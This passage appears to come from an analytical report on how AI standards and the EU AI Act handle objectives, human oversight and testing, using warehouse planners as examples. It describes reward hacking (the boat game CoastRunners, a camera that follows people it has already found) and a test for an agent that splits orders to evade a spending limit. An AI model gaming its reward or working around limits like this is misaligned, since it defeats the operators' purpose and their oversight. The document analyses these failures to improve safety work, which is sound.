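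In a warehouse, the two approaches can lead to different decisions about the same event. If the company's objective is throughput, a vehicle braking for a picker counts as a small loss, and a near miss that delays nobody counts as no loss. An analysis centred on people would treat the near miss as the worse of the two.

The criticism applies well to the opening principles of ISO/IEC 23894 but less so to ISO/IEC 42001. Clause 6.1.2 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to identify risks that help or hinder its AI objectives and to assess the consequences for individuals and societies. Clause 6.1.4 adds a separate impact assessment, which must cover foreseeable misuse and feed into the risk assessment. A certified warehouse therefore could not leave injuries out of its assessments. However, the company still decides which risks are acceptable, and its own designated managers approve any remaining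 risk. No clause specifies what should happen when a company's output target conflicts with the safety of its pickers.

The draft European standard on risk management, prEN 18228, takes the approach the JRC wanted. The text SIST circulated covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and "is not intended for managing risk faced by organizations". It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, where "objective" means impartial. It doesn't specify acceptable levels, so providers still decide how much risk is acceptable.

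The criticism is about organisational objectives, not loss or reward functions, so a standard could fully address it without requiring anyone to examine what the model maximises.

### Explicit and implicit objectives in European law

European law attributes objectives to the AI system itself. The AI Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer how to generate outputs "for explicit or implicit objectives", and prEN 18228 repeats the phrase. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) describe explicit objectives as goals that a developer encodes directly, for example by having the system optimise a cost function or a cumulative reward, so these are the same as the training objective. Implicit objectives are unstated goals that an observer can deduce from the system's behaviour or underlying assumptions. They may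 come from the training data or from the system's interaction with its surroundings, so they are close to the learned goal.

The guidelines also distinguish a system's objectives from its intended purpose. Under Recital 12 of the Act, the two may differ. The European Commission gives the example of a company's virtual assistant, whose objective might be to answer questions about a set of documents accurately and with few failures. Its intended purpose might be to help one department do its work. Achieving that purpose also depends on the format of the documents, the staff's questions, the instructions and how the assistant fits into the department's routine.

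This describes the problem more clearly than either international standard does, but it has little legal effect on objectives. It is part of a definition, which determines whether the Act applies. A system whose objective conflicts with its intended purpose is still an AI system, and the definition does not require anyone to fix the conflict. The guidelines are also not binding.

They may also put some planners outside the Act. The European Commission excludes systems that merely speed up or approximate established optimisation methods, and systems based on classical heuristics, which follow rules fixed by programmers. One of its examples is a satellite network that uses machine learning to predict traffic and allocate power and bandwidth, with results similar to those of established methods. A planner that predicts orders and allocates vehicles has much the same structure. But the guidelines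 also list "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that can make software an AI system, so a supplier could argue either way. If the exclusion applies, it will tend to cover planners that follow a short, hand-written formula, even though their objectives are the easiest to inspect.

The definitions in prEN 18228 affect which risks analysts will look for. It defines foreseeable misuse as use that departs from the intended purpose and can result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. A manager who runs the planner with twice the permitted number of vehicles is misusing it. The definition does not cover a planner that raises its score by sending vehicles too close to people, because that planner may be running exactly as the manual describes.

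The draft's definition of performance, the system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, is more useful here. Under this definition, a planner that maximised its formula perfectly but produced dangerous routes would perform badly. A test based on it would compare what the system does with what the provider sells it for. The contents list has headings on intended purpose, foreseeable misuse, characteristics related to risks, and hazards, but none on the training objective. The training objective might be covered under characteristics related to risks, but it is unclear from the heading alone whether a provider must examine it.

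### Annex IV, point 2(b)

Annex IV of the AI Act contains the closest thing to a requirement on the training objective. It lists what the provider of a high-risk system must put in its technical documentation. Under point 2(b) in the European Commission's *Annex IV*, this includes the quantity that the provider built the system to optimise and how much its various "parameters" matter. The documentation must also describe the general logic of the algorithms and the rationale and assumptions behind the main design choices.

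If a planner is high-risk, its provider therefore has to write down that it rewards picks and penalises hard braking. Treating the formula as a technical detail that can be left out would be a poor reading of the text. The provider should also have to explain the penalty, since its size is one of the main design choices.

The word "parameters" is ambiguous. In machine learning it usually means the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, but there may be billions of these, and nobody could describe the relevance of each. Since the sentence is about what the system optimises for, the word more plausibly means the factors that the system takes into account and how much each one counts. A provider who wanted to disclose less could read it more narrowly, for example as the main inputs.

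Point 2(b) also requires the provider to describe trade-off decisions, but only those regarding the technical solutions it adopted to comply with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. If the provider treats the braking penalty as a way of reducing risk, it should describe the trade-off between speed and braking. But if it treats the penalty as a matter of fuel, wear or damaged goods, it can argue that the trade-off is commercial and falls outside this requirement.

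The provider doesn't have to show that the training objective suits the intended purpose, although Annex IV separately requires each of the elements needed for that comparison. Point 1(a) covers the intended purpose, and point 3 covers foreseeable unintended outcomes and sources of risk in view of that purpose. Point 4 comes closest to requiring a justification, because the provider must describe why its performance metrics are appropriate for the system. However, a performance metric measures the finished system and can be quite different from the quantity used in training. An inspector could compare these entries and notice a mismatch, but the annex does not require the provider to make the comparison first or to change the objective.

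Few industrial systems will need this documentation anyway, since a planner that only routes vehicles will usually not be high-risk.

### A worked example: the penalty for hard braking

Suppose the planner scores each plan as picks per hour minus a penalty w for each hard-braking event in that hour. Avoiding one event is then worth w picks. Plan A achieves 120 picks with 6 events, and plan B achieves 112 picks with 1 event.

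- Score of plan A = 120 − 6w
- Score of plan B = 112 − w

The scores are equal when 120 − 6w = 112 − w, so 8 = 5w and w = 1.6. Below 1.6 the planner chooses plan A, and above 1.6 it chooses plan B.

| w | Score of plan A | Score of plan B | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 112 | A |
| 1.5 | 111 | 110.5 | A |
| 1.6 | 110.4 | 110.4 | Tie |
| 1.7 | 109.8 | 110.3 | B |
| 2 | 108 | 110 | B |

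If an engineer makes the small change of lowering w from 1.7 to 1.5, the warehouse gets 64 more picks and 40 more hard stops over an eight-hour shift, even though the winning score is only half a pick ahead at either setting.

Neither the company's objectives nor the intended purpose determines w. "Safe and efficient routes" could describe both plans. An organisational objective of reducing hard braking favours plan B but doesn't specify how many picks the company would give up for less hard braking. Someone has to choose w, and in practice that may be the engineer who tuned the model until the routes looked sensible.

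The definition of an event affects the planner's choice as much as the penalty does. Suppose the engineers raise the deceleration threshold for recording hard braking, so that plan A now has 3 recorded events and plan B still has 1. The two plans then score equally at w = 4. At w = 2, the planner switches from plan B to plan A, even though the vehicles in each plan move as before.

| Provision | Status | What it would make someone record about w |
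|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001, clause 6.2 | Requirement | Targets for picks or braking, if the company chooses them, but not w |
| ISO/IEC 42001, control A.6.2.3 | Requirement, unless the company justifies leaving the control out | The design, which should include the formula, but no defence of w |
| ISO/IEC 42001, annex B on goals | Guidance | Why the company wants a planner |
| ISO/IEC 23894, annexes A and B | Guidance | Nothing specific to w |
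| prEN 18228, risk identification | Draft | Hazards from vehicles; the headings do not show whether w is included |
| AI Act, Annex IV, point 2(b) | Law, for high-risk systems only | The formula, the importance of w and the reasons for it |

A company can record w without justifying it. A serious justification would need evidence of how often hard stops precede injuries or falling loads, and a reason for accepting that rate in exchange for the extra picks. None of the provisions in the table clearly requires this evidence. Point 2(b) requires a rationale, but a company could meet that requirement by saying it chose 1.5 because that value gave the best throughput in trials.

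The supplier may also leave w as a setting for the customer. A warehouse manager could then lower it before Christmas to get more orders out. The supplier's documentation would describe the default value and perhaps the permitted range, but not the value in use that week. ISO/IEC 42001 applies to users too, and a certified warehouse could include a rule about the setting in its objectives for responsible use, but the standard would not require it to.

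Some engineers would avoid the problem by setting a limit, such as no more than two hard stops per hour, which would reject plan A at any value of w. Safety would then be a condition every plan must meet, and the planner couldn't trade it for more picks. But someone would have to justify the limit, which is a matter for test thresholds.

### Can hazard analysis catch a bad objective?

A safety engineer might reply that nobody needs to review the formula. In hazard analysis, engineers identify how a machine could hurt someone, estimate the risk and look for ways to reduce it. A vehicle that can hit a picker is a hazard whether w is 0 or 10. If a reliable separate system stops the vehicle in time, the planner's objective matters much less.

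Reviewing the formula for a model's training objective would not be enough, because the learned goal may differ from it and is hard to find by inspecting the model. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety-related systems, says that people may be unable to understand, analyse or verify the parameters of complex models such as neural networks. India adopted the report as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It contains no requirements, but it discusses training objectives much more directly than ISO/IEC 42001 does.

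It also describes a difficulty for hazard analysis. In conventional software, engineers write a specification and can trace each safety measure to a statement in it. In machine learning, that specification is replaced by the choice of training data and, where there is one, the loss function. An analyst who wants to know how the planner should behave when a picker steps out from behind a rack may find no written requirement for this case, only thousands of recorded trips and a loss function. The loss function is then one of the few short statements of what the developers wanted, so analysts who ignore it lose useful evidence.

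The report describes "reward hacking", in which a system scores well in a way that defeats the purpose of the reward. In its hypothetical example, a camera sweeps an area and earns a reward for detecting people. The camera learns that it can earn rewards constantly by following people it has already found, so it may miss critical events elsewhere.

In 2016, OpenAI reported that its researchers had trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, using the game's score as the reward. Players earn points by hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that a program with a high score would also finish the race. Instead, the program learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into others and went the wrong way, but its average score was about 20 per cent higher than that of human players.

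A hazard analysis of the boat would have caught part of this. An analyst would have listed collisions and fire as obvious dangers without looking at the reward, and a limit on collisions would have prevented the worst of the damage. But the analyst would have had no reason to list the circling, even though the program was failing at the task it was supposed to learn, because a boat that goes round in circles without hitting anything endangers nobody.

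For many industrial systems, that is tolerable for safety, and the safety engineer's reply is strongest for these systems. If a warehouse planner inflates its pick count by handling easy orders first and leaving the difficult ones until evening, customers will complain and the company will lose money, but the vehicles will still stop for people.

It is much weaker where failing at the task is itself the danger, as in the report's camera example. Every detection is correct, no component has broken and nobody has misused the system, yet part of the floor is unwatched. To list this hazard in advance, an analyst would have to imagine a camera that is too successful at finding one person. Someone who had read the reward function would be far more likely to think of it, because the function rewards detections but not coverage of the whole area.

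Hazard analysis is also little help in choosing w. An analyst may conclude that the vehicles' brakes make both plan A and plan B acceptable, so whoever sets the penalty must decide whether to accept the 40 extra hard stops per shift. Those stops could affect staff gradually, for example through the strain of working beside vehicles that keep stopping abruptly, and an analyst who concentrates on collisions can easily miss such effects.

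The available guidance on hazard analysis for machines is narrower than assumed in the reply. ISO/TR 22100-5 (ISO, 2021), a technical report on machine learning in the risk assessment of machinery, covers applications designed to act within specific limits and excludes those designed to act beyond them. For a robot arm, those limits can be physical. But a planner instructs many machines, and each vehicle can stay within its own limits on speed and movement while the plan sends too many of them through one crowded aisle.

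A bad objective is also harder to fix when it is discovered late. The Bureau of Indian Standards text explains that if developers add training data to deal with one risk, the new data can disturb the measures they took against others, because they cannot separate the parts of a trained model's behaviour. An objective can become unsuitable as circumstances change, too. In an example about drift, a company increases a machine's speed, and a model that judges safe distances is then wrong even though its sensor readings look the same. Similarly, a braking penalty that made sense for slow vehicles could be too low for faster ones. ISO/IEC 42001 advises companies to monitor whether a system that keeps learning still meets its "design goals", but this helps only if they wrote the goals down.

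The technical report suggests two remedies for reward hacking. Developers can add an independent system that checks whether the main system has earned its rewards and learns to counter its reward hacking. They can also train a separate reward function in advance, based only on the outcome they want and not directly linked to the system's main function. For the camera, the independent system might check how much of the floor the camera had covered in the last minute. Both remedies require someone to compare the reward with the purpose, a review that the standards leave out.

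These remedies could one day become requirements. AI Standards Hub's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, a catalogue entry last updated in April 2025, lists an ISO project with the subtitle "Part 1: Requirements". The entry does not show what the project will contain. If its drafters make the passage on reward hacking a requirement, developers of AI for safety functions will have to examine their reward functions to claim conformity, though the rule might still not apply to a planner with no safety function.

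## Human oversight: monitoring, overriding and stopping

If nobody has to examine what engineers trained a route planner to pursue, the people who work with it may be the only ones who can catch a bad plan. Human oversight means arrangements by which people monitor an AI system and can intervene in its operation. It consists of several powers, and a warehouse supervisor can have some of them without the others:

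- Monitoring means watching the system closely enough to notice a problem. The supervisor sees on a screen that the planner is sending more and more trucks through aisle 6.
- Disregarding an output means not acting on it. The planner suggests closing a loading dock, and the supervisor leaves it open.
- Overriding means replacing the system's decision with a human one. The supervisor sends a truck down aisle 9 instead of aisle 6.
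- Reversing means undoing an output that has already taken effect. The planner has moved fifty pallets to the wrong zone, and the supervisor has them brought back.
- Stopping in a safe state means halting the system in a condition that endangers nobody. A truck with a raised load lowers it before shutting down and does not park across a fire exit.

People can disregard an AI system's advice only if the system waits for them to act on it. A truck that steers itself has usually carried out its decision before anyone can disregard it. Reversing the decision may put a pallet back where it was, but it can't undo an injury. Cutting the power stops the truck but may leave its load hanging over someone. All these ways of intervening depend on monitoring, because an operator has to notice the truck's route before rejecting it.

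### ISO/IEC 42001: oversight as advice

Table A.1 of ISO/IEC 42001 lists 38 controls, and none contains the words "human oversight" or "override". Both terms appear in annex B, which gives guidance on the controls. In the Bureau of Indian Standards copy, B.6.1.3 advises developers to consider oversight requirements, including processes and tools, especially for systems that can affect people. It also lists "usability and controllability". B.5.3 suggests recording oversight capabilities in the impact assessment, and B.3.2 and B.4.6 mention oversight as an area that may need its own roles and staff.

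The word "override" occurs twice, each time in a list of things a company "can" do. Under B.8.2, the information for users can include how and when to override the system. Under B.9.3, oversight can include reviewers with "authority to override decisions made by the AI system". The annex comes closest to covering reversal or stopping in B.6.2.7, where a plan for managing failures can include a rollback or turning off some features. The annex does not mention halting in a safe state.

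Annex B is labelled normative, but a company only has to consider its guidance, so it can decide against an override without recording why. The annex also repeats nearly every control in Table A.1 but replaces "shall" with "should", so an auditor has to work from the table.

An auditor therefore can't record a nonconformity just because a warehouse has no override, but can sometimes record one on other grounds. If the company's own risk treatment names the power to reject routes as a necessary control, clause 8.1 requires the company to implement that control and monitor whether it works. Control A.9.4, on using a system according to its documentation, may be more useful in practice. If the supplier's manual calls for a trained supervisor on every shift, a night shift without one breaches the control, unless the company has justified leaving the control out.

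Suppose two certified warehouses run the same trucks. The first has decided that its supervisors must be able to reject routes. The second relies on the trucks' automatic brakes, has assessed the remaining risk and has management's approval. An auditor can fault the first warehouse if its "reject" button is broken, but can't fault the second for not having one.

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025), which matches the Act's requirements with ways of checking them, shows the same limit. Its check that an operator can take control at any time comes from research on how people supervise machines, while it cites ISO/IEC 42001 for checking whether the company has defined and documented its oversight arrangements.

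### Article 14: what the provider must make possible

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, *Human Oversight*, requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in intended use and in foreseeable misuse.

The oversight measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build them into the system, "when technically feasible", specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The provider can therefore shift some of the work to the deployer. For example, a supplier of scheduling software could build in a screen that makes managers review unusual rankings, or state in the manual that managers should review them.

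Article 14(4) sets out what the provider must enable the overseers to do. The shift scheduler that ranks warehouse workers on their punctuality and refusals is a high-risk system, so its overseers must be able to understand its capacities and limits and monitor it well enough to spot anomalies, such as a sudden fall in the ranking of everyone on the night shift. They must be able to interpret its output correctly, decide not to use the system in a particular situation, and disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

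These are much closer to product requirements than anything in ISO/IEC 42001, although they apply only "as appropriate and proportionate". A provider could reasonably argue that a scheduler needs no elaborate stop procedure because last week's rota is a safe enough fallback, but it would be harder to argue that managers don't need to be able to change a shift.

Article 14 doesn't require anyone to use these powers or to be present. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a paper on the enforcement of oversight duties, describes it as a capability standard, meaning that a person must be able to override the system. The paper adds that a regulator can verify this capability no better than a client can. That seems too pessimistic for a stop button, which an inspector can press, but it is fair for an overseer's ability to recognise a bad ranking.

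A supervisor of forty trucks cannot approve every route, and Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require it. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) defines an overseer as someone who can intervene but is not needed for each decision. It contrasts this with Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing and is naturally read as putting a person into the decision process. The paper argues that well-implemented oversight may protect people better than involving a person in every decision, because Article 14 requires the oversight to be effective. Someone who has to approve 300 routes an hour will probably reject very few.

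The wording is weaker on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The provider must enable overseers to "remain aware" of this tendency, and could argue that a paragraph in the training manual is enough. Awareness does not necessarily change what people do. The provider also has little control over how long shifts are or how many screens an overseer watches, which may determine whether the overseer checks anything.

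*From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) counts twelve requirements in Article 14 and links eight of them to risks specific to AI, such as automation bias and insufficient means for people to intervene. In Article 13, on information for deployers, it links only two of sixteen. The legislators therefore recognised that oversight can fail because of how people and systems interact, though they left the remedy vague.

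VDE's *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026), from the German association for electrical engineering, tells providers to build in constraints that the system cannot override. The idea comes from recital 73 of the Act, which is not binding on its own. Article 14 does not mention such constraints. Apart from that recital, these texts address human error and malfunction, but not a system that acts against its overseer.

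### Article 26: what the company using the system must do

Under Article 26, a company that uses a high-risk system (the deployer) must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. As VDE summarises, the deployer must also follow the instructions for use, carry out the oversight measures, ensure that its input data are relevant and representative, and suspend use if risks or malfunctions arise.

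The provider therefore determines what an overseer can do, and the deployer determines who oversees the system and under what conditions. Article 26 sets no limit on how many systems one person may oversee and no minimum time for a decision. For example, a warehouse could buy a scheduler with a well-designed override screen but give one manager only ten minutes a day to review 400 shifts.

"Authority" is the article's most demanding requirement. A supervisor who needs a manager's consent before changing a rota clearly lacks it. The position is less clear if the company lets the supervisor make changes but counts each one against their performance target. A regulator could argue that such a supervisor lacks real authority, but no case will test the point before the duties start to apply in December 2027.

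Article 26 does not cover AI in machinery, so a warehouse's duty to assign staff to oversee a truck's collision system will have to come from workplace law or future machinery rules.

### The draft European standard, prEN 18229-3

Article 14 does not specify how quickly an override must work or how to test for automation bias. A draft European standard, prEN 18229-3, covers these subjects. DIN, the German standards body, says in its catalogue entry *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) that the draft appeared on 7 August 2026 and was open for comment until 7 October.

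Older guides give a different standard number for human oversight. VDE expected EN 18229-1 to cover it, together with logging and transparency, as did Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), in its non-binding guide. The drafters have since separated these subjects. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the May draft of Part 1, covers only logging, although it has a clause on recording events that help a deployer monitor a system.

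Part 3 of the *AI trustworthiness framework*, from the British standards body BSI, includes both requirements and guidance. It is mainly for organisations in any sector that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. A warehouse that buys a finished system is therefore not the main audience, though its supplier may pass on instructions based on the standard.

DIN's published contents list shows which subjects the document covers and roughly how much space each gets, but not which provisions are requirements.

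#### Reaction timeframe

Clause 5.2 connects oversight with risk management. It begins with identifying risk scenarios, followed by a subclause headed "Reaction timeframe". The heading doesn't specify a length of time.

Suppose a truck travels at 2 metres per second and a remote supervisor who is already watching the right screen needs 1.5 seconds to see a danger, decide and press a button. The truck travels 2 × 1.5 = 3 metres before the brakes start to work. If a picker steps out 3 metres ahead, the truck reaches the picker at full speed just as the brakes engage.

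Braking at a steady 2 metres per second squared takes another 1 metre, which is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, or 2² ÷ (2 × 2). The truck therefore needs 4 metres in total to stop.

| What triggers the stop | Assumed delay | Distance before braking | Total distance to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic sensor | 0.2 s | 0.4 m | 1.4 m |
| Attentive supervisor | 1.5 s | 3 m | 4 m |
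| Supervisor looking at another screen | 5 s | 10 m | 11 m |

To stop within 3 metres, the truck would have to slow to about 1.6 metres per second with the attentive supervisor and about 0.6 metres per second, well below walking pace, with the distracted one. Few warehouses would accept such low speeds, so protection in the aisle has to come from automatic sensors, interlocks and emergency stops within reach. A supervisor can still help over longer periods, for example by closing an aisle after a series of near misses.

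The drafters evidently considered such cases, because 5.2.4 is headed "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention". The heading does not show what a provider must do when intervention is infeasible. A requirement for automatic protection would make the truck safer, but a requirement only to document the infeasibility would not reduce the risk to the picker.

Clause 5.2 also has subclauses on "Overload and conflict" and on reviewing who has been assigned to oversight. These could cover how much one person can reasonably watch, which Article 26 does not address.

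#### Three categories of measure

Clause 5.3 divides oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. In the ordinary sense of these terms, retrospective review would include a manager checking last week's shift rankings for unfair patterns. Alert-triggered intervention would include a supervisor responding to an alert from a truck about a blocked aisle, and continuous monitoring would include someone watching a crane's movements throughout a lift.

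The category chosen for a system matters because retrospective review can correct a pay decision but comes too late to prevent a collision. Alerts reduce how much attention people must give the system, but they cover only problems that the system or a separate monitor can detect. A planner that assigns high confidence to a wrong plan may not raise an alert. Continuous monitoring doesn't depend on alerts, but it takes the most attention and relies on someone staying alert for hours while very little happens.

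Clause 5.4 covers measures that the provider leaves to the deployer. Its subclauses include conditions for doing so and "Limitations on residual risk", which suggests that the drafters were concerned that providers might pass on too much. VDE expected the instructions for use to specify the competence that the deployer's overseers need.

#### Automation bias and the four functions

Clause 5.5 separates awareness of automation bias from testing for it. Article 14 mentions only awareness, so a requirement to test would add substantially to it. But the clause is less than a page long, which leaves little room for a detailed method.

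*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) compares two approaches to checking oversight. A checklist is simple to apply, but it may not show that oversight reduces risk. It could also grow indefinitely, since someone could always add another item, such as overseers' skills or maximum shift length. The other approach is to test oversight empirically. For example, a warehouse could insert 20 unsafe routes into a simulated shift and count how many the supervisor rejects. Because a supervisor who rejected every route would catch all 20, the warehouse would also have to count the safe routes rejected by mistake.

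Clause 5.7, "Functional requirements for designated person intervention functions", has subclauses called "Disregard", "Override", "Reverse" and "Safe state transition". These match the wording of Article 14(4), and the word "functional" suggests that they concern what the system does. If they contain measurable requirements, such as a maximum time between pressing a button and reaching a safe state, a tester could check them on the finished product. The four subclauses take up about two pages. The draft gives about three pages to remote biometric identification, which has special rules in Article 14 but is used in hardly any warehouses.

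| Power | ISO/IEC 42001 | AI Act, Article 14(4) | prEN 18229-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Control on system monitoring; human oversight only in guidance | Required, point (a) | Clause 5.3.4 |
| Disregarding | Not named | Required, point (d) | Clause 5.7.2 |
| Overriding | Guidance: "can" | Required, point (d) | Clause 5.7.3 |
| Reversing | Guidance: rollback as an example | Required, point (d) | Clause 5.7.4 |
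| Stopping in a safe state | Guidance: turning off features, no safe state | Required, point (e) | Clause 5.7.5 |

The duties in the Article 14 column are subject to what is appropriate and proportionate, and they apply only to high-risk systems.

### Handing over control: ISO/IEC TS 8200 and ISO/IEC 42105

A person who has to take over a moving machine needs more than an override button. In April 2024, ISO and IEC published a technical specification on this problem, ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems*. Its catalogue page lists four areas: observing and changing a system's state, the process and cost of transferring control, reacting to uncertainty during a transfer, and verification and validation.

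When a truck meets a fallen pallet and asks a remote operator to drive it, the operator first needs to know the truck's speed, load and surroundings. The transfer takes time, during which the truck must either keep control or wait in a safe state. If the connection drops halfway, the truck and the operator may each act as if the other were driving. AI standards that treat an override as a single act leave out most of this, so TS 8200 addresses a gap. Its scope describes a "basic framework" of principles, characteristics and approaches, which seems more like help for designers than a set of limits that a truck has to meet.

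A good handover also depends on the system detecting that it needs help. A truck that misclassifies the fallen pallet as a shadow, for example, won't alert anyone to take over. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, lists the belief that automated systems will transfer control to people in atypical situations as a flawed assumption about oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

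ISO and IEC are also preparing ISO/IEC 42105, which extends TS 8200 to human control and monitoring more generally. A twelve-week ballot on the draft, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), opened on 24 November 2025, according to its project page. The document is for all types of organisation and covers the whole life of a system, but it offers guidance, as its title indicates. A separate ISO project on human-machine teaming, still at an early stage, is meant to specify requirements for how organisations implement it.

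### Do people use an override well?

The calculation for the truck assumed that the supervisor would recognise the danger and act on it. The EDPS also considers it a flawed assumption that automation does not influence human judgement, and good experimental evidence supports this view.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers made the suggestions correct for the first ten images and wrong for twelve of the next forty. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. The figures for the most experienced were 82 and 46 per cent, so even they were wrong more often than right after a bad suggestion. A warehouse supervisor will often have less training than these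 specialists and less time for each decision.

Interface design can improve human oversight. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024), Senoner and colleagues had workers at an electronics factory make 9,600 judgements about whether products were defective. One group saw only the AI's assessment, while the other also saw a heat map of the image areas that had influenced the assessment. The group with the heat map performed 7.7 percentage points better. This supports Article 14's emphasis on interfaces, at least for inspection tasks in which a worker can check the highlighted spot for a scratch. A route plan that depends on forty trucks would probably be harder to explain with such a simple picture.

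People also override systems for reasons unrelated to catching errors. *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* (Sun and colleagues, 2022) studied packing in Alibaba's warehouses, where workers received software-generated instructions on which box to use and how to fill it. They departed from the instructions for 5.8 per cent of packages. Some had information that the software lacked and found a better solution, while others took a larger box because they found the instructions too awkward to follow. Overall, the departures slowed packing.

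The researchers then changed the software to predict when workers would switch to a larger box and adjust its instructions in advance. In a randomised trial, the share of these packages that workers switched fell from 29.5 to 23.8 per cent. Safety was not at stake, but the study shows why auditors should interpret override counts carefully. A high count may mean that workers are alert or that the instructions are bad, and a low count may mean that the system is good or that workers have stopped checking.

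The broadest evidence comes from *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, by about 0.23 standard deviations. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people. This is a problem for oversight because companies mostly automate tasks that AI does well, where human corrections are most likely to make the average result worse.

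But an average can hide the cases that oversight exists for. A supervisor who slightly worsens a thousand ordinary routes but stops one truck from entering an aisle full of people may well be worth having. Most of the experiments measured overall performance on a task, so they provide little evidence about rare, severe failures. A company would need to test for those separately, with scenarios that its overseers don't expect.

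### The objection that oversight legitimises bad systems

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, reaches a harsher conclusion in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require. In his view, the policies therefore make flawed algorithms look acceptable without fixing them, and let vendors and agencies avoid responsibility because a person was supposed to catch the mistakes.

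The argument also applies to the scheduler that ranks workers. Suppose it penalises people who refuse night shifts, even for medical reasons. The supplier can point out that managers may override any ranking, and the warehouse can add that it trained them to do so. If a manager with 400 shifts to review misses the problem, both companies have followed their procedures, and the manager gets the blame for a fault in the software.

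Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the proposal and reject it.

One reply to Green is that the AI Act treats human oversight as an additional safeguard. Article 14(2) refers in particular to risks that persist despite the other requirements, which include risk management, data quality and accuracy. According to the Commission's draft guidelines, a provider also can't avoid high-risk status by adding a human reviewer. This reply works reasonably well for high-risk systems, provided that authorities enforce the other requirements. It doesn't work for an ordinary production-planning system, where a supplier may voluntarily offer a human override as the main reassurance.

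Others accept Green's evidence but think better conditions can make oversight work. Sterz and colleagues, in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), argue that overseers need enough power over the system, access to the relevant facts, control over their own actions, and intentions that fit their role. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* likewise treats preparation and the ability to reduce risk as part of what makes someone an overseer. On this view, the manager who has ten minutes for 400 shifts is not providing oversight, and the warehouse is in breach.

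This is a good answer in principle, but it needs someone to check the conditions. For a truck's stop function, an inspector can measure the stopping distance. Green's objection is strongest for cases like a manager's judgement of shift rankings, where there may be no agreed right answer to measure against. A requirement in prEN 18229-3 to test overseers with planted errors, and to redesign the system or its oversight if they miss too many, would provide much of the evidence Green wants. Requiring only that overseers be warned about automation bias would not answer the objection.

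## Behavioural testing: what must be tested and against what

Planted errors test the people who watch a system, but someone also has to test the system. A behavioural test measures what the finished system does in chosen situations, which a review of its records cannot show. There are several kinds, and a warehouse truck that passes one can fail another:

- An accuracy test compares the system's outputs with known right answers under normal conditions. Engineers show the truck's camera system 10,000 images and count how often it correctly reports a person.
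- A robustness test repeats the measurement under worse conditions, such as dust on the lens or a flickering lamp.
- A scenario test puts the whole system through a situation, in simulation or on site. A picker steps out from behind a rack while the truck is carrying a raised load.
- In an adversarial test, someone tries to make the system fail, for example by wearing a jacket with a pattern that the camera system mistakes for shelving.
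- A tendency test gives the system latitude and records what it does. Testers give an ordering agent a stock target that it cannot reach within its spending limit, then check whether it splits orders to get round the limit.

Only the tendency test deals directly with what a system pursues. It could show that a planner has learned to send trucks too close to people, even if nobody has read its reward function.

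### ISO/IEC 42001: the company chooses the tests

Control A.6.2.4 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to define and document "verification and validation measures" for an AI system and to specify criteria for their use. Verification checks a system against its specification, and validation checks whether it suits its intended use. The control doesn't specify any test or limit. Read literally, it doesn't require a pass mark either, because the criteria could state only when to run a measure.

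Pass marks appear in the guidance, B.6.2.4. In the Bureau of Indian Standards copy, this advises companies to document evaluation criteria, which can include acceptable error rates and stricter limits for more demanding uses, and says the system "should be evaluated against the documented criteria". Because this is only advice, a company could define and document a test, never run it, and still comply with A.6.2.4.

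Under the guidance, a company whose system misses its criteria should reconsider or manage the shortcomings in the intended use and the performance requirements, and decide how to deal with the effects on people. It could sensibly keep the truck out of aisles with pedestrians, but it could also relax the limit. The company can list in advance acceptable reasons for missing a minimum level, such as poor image resolution. In a dusty hall, that could excuse the failure that matters most, although the guidance advises having a way to deal with the poor performance.

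Control A.6.2.5 is firmer, requiring the company to ensure that "appropriate requirements are met prior to deployment". If a warehouse's own release criteria include a braking test, an auditor who finds that the trucks went into service without passing it can record a nonconformity. But the standard does not specify what the criteria must contain. The guidance lists passing tests as one option alongside performance metrics, user testing and management sign-off, and a company could try to rely on the sign-off alone. The company can also leave out either control if it justifies doing so, as with other controls in annex A.

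### Articles 9 and 15 of the AI Act

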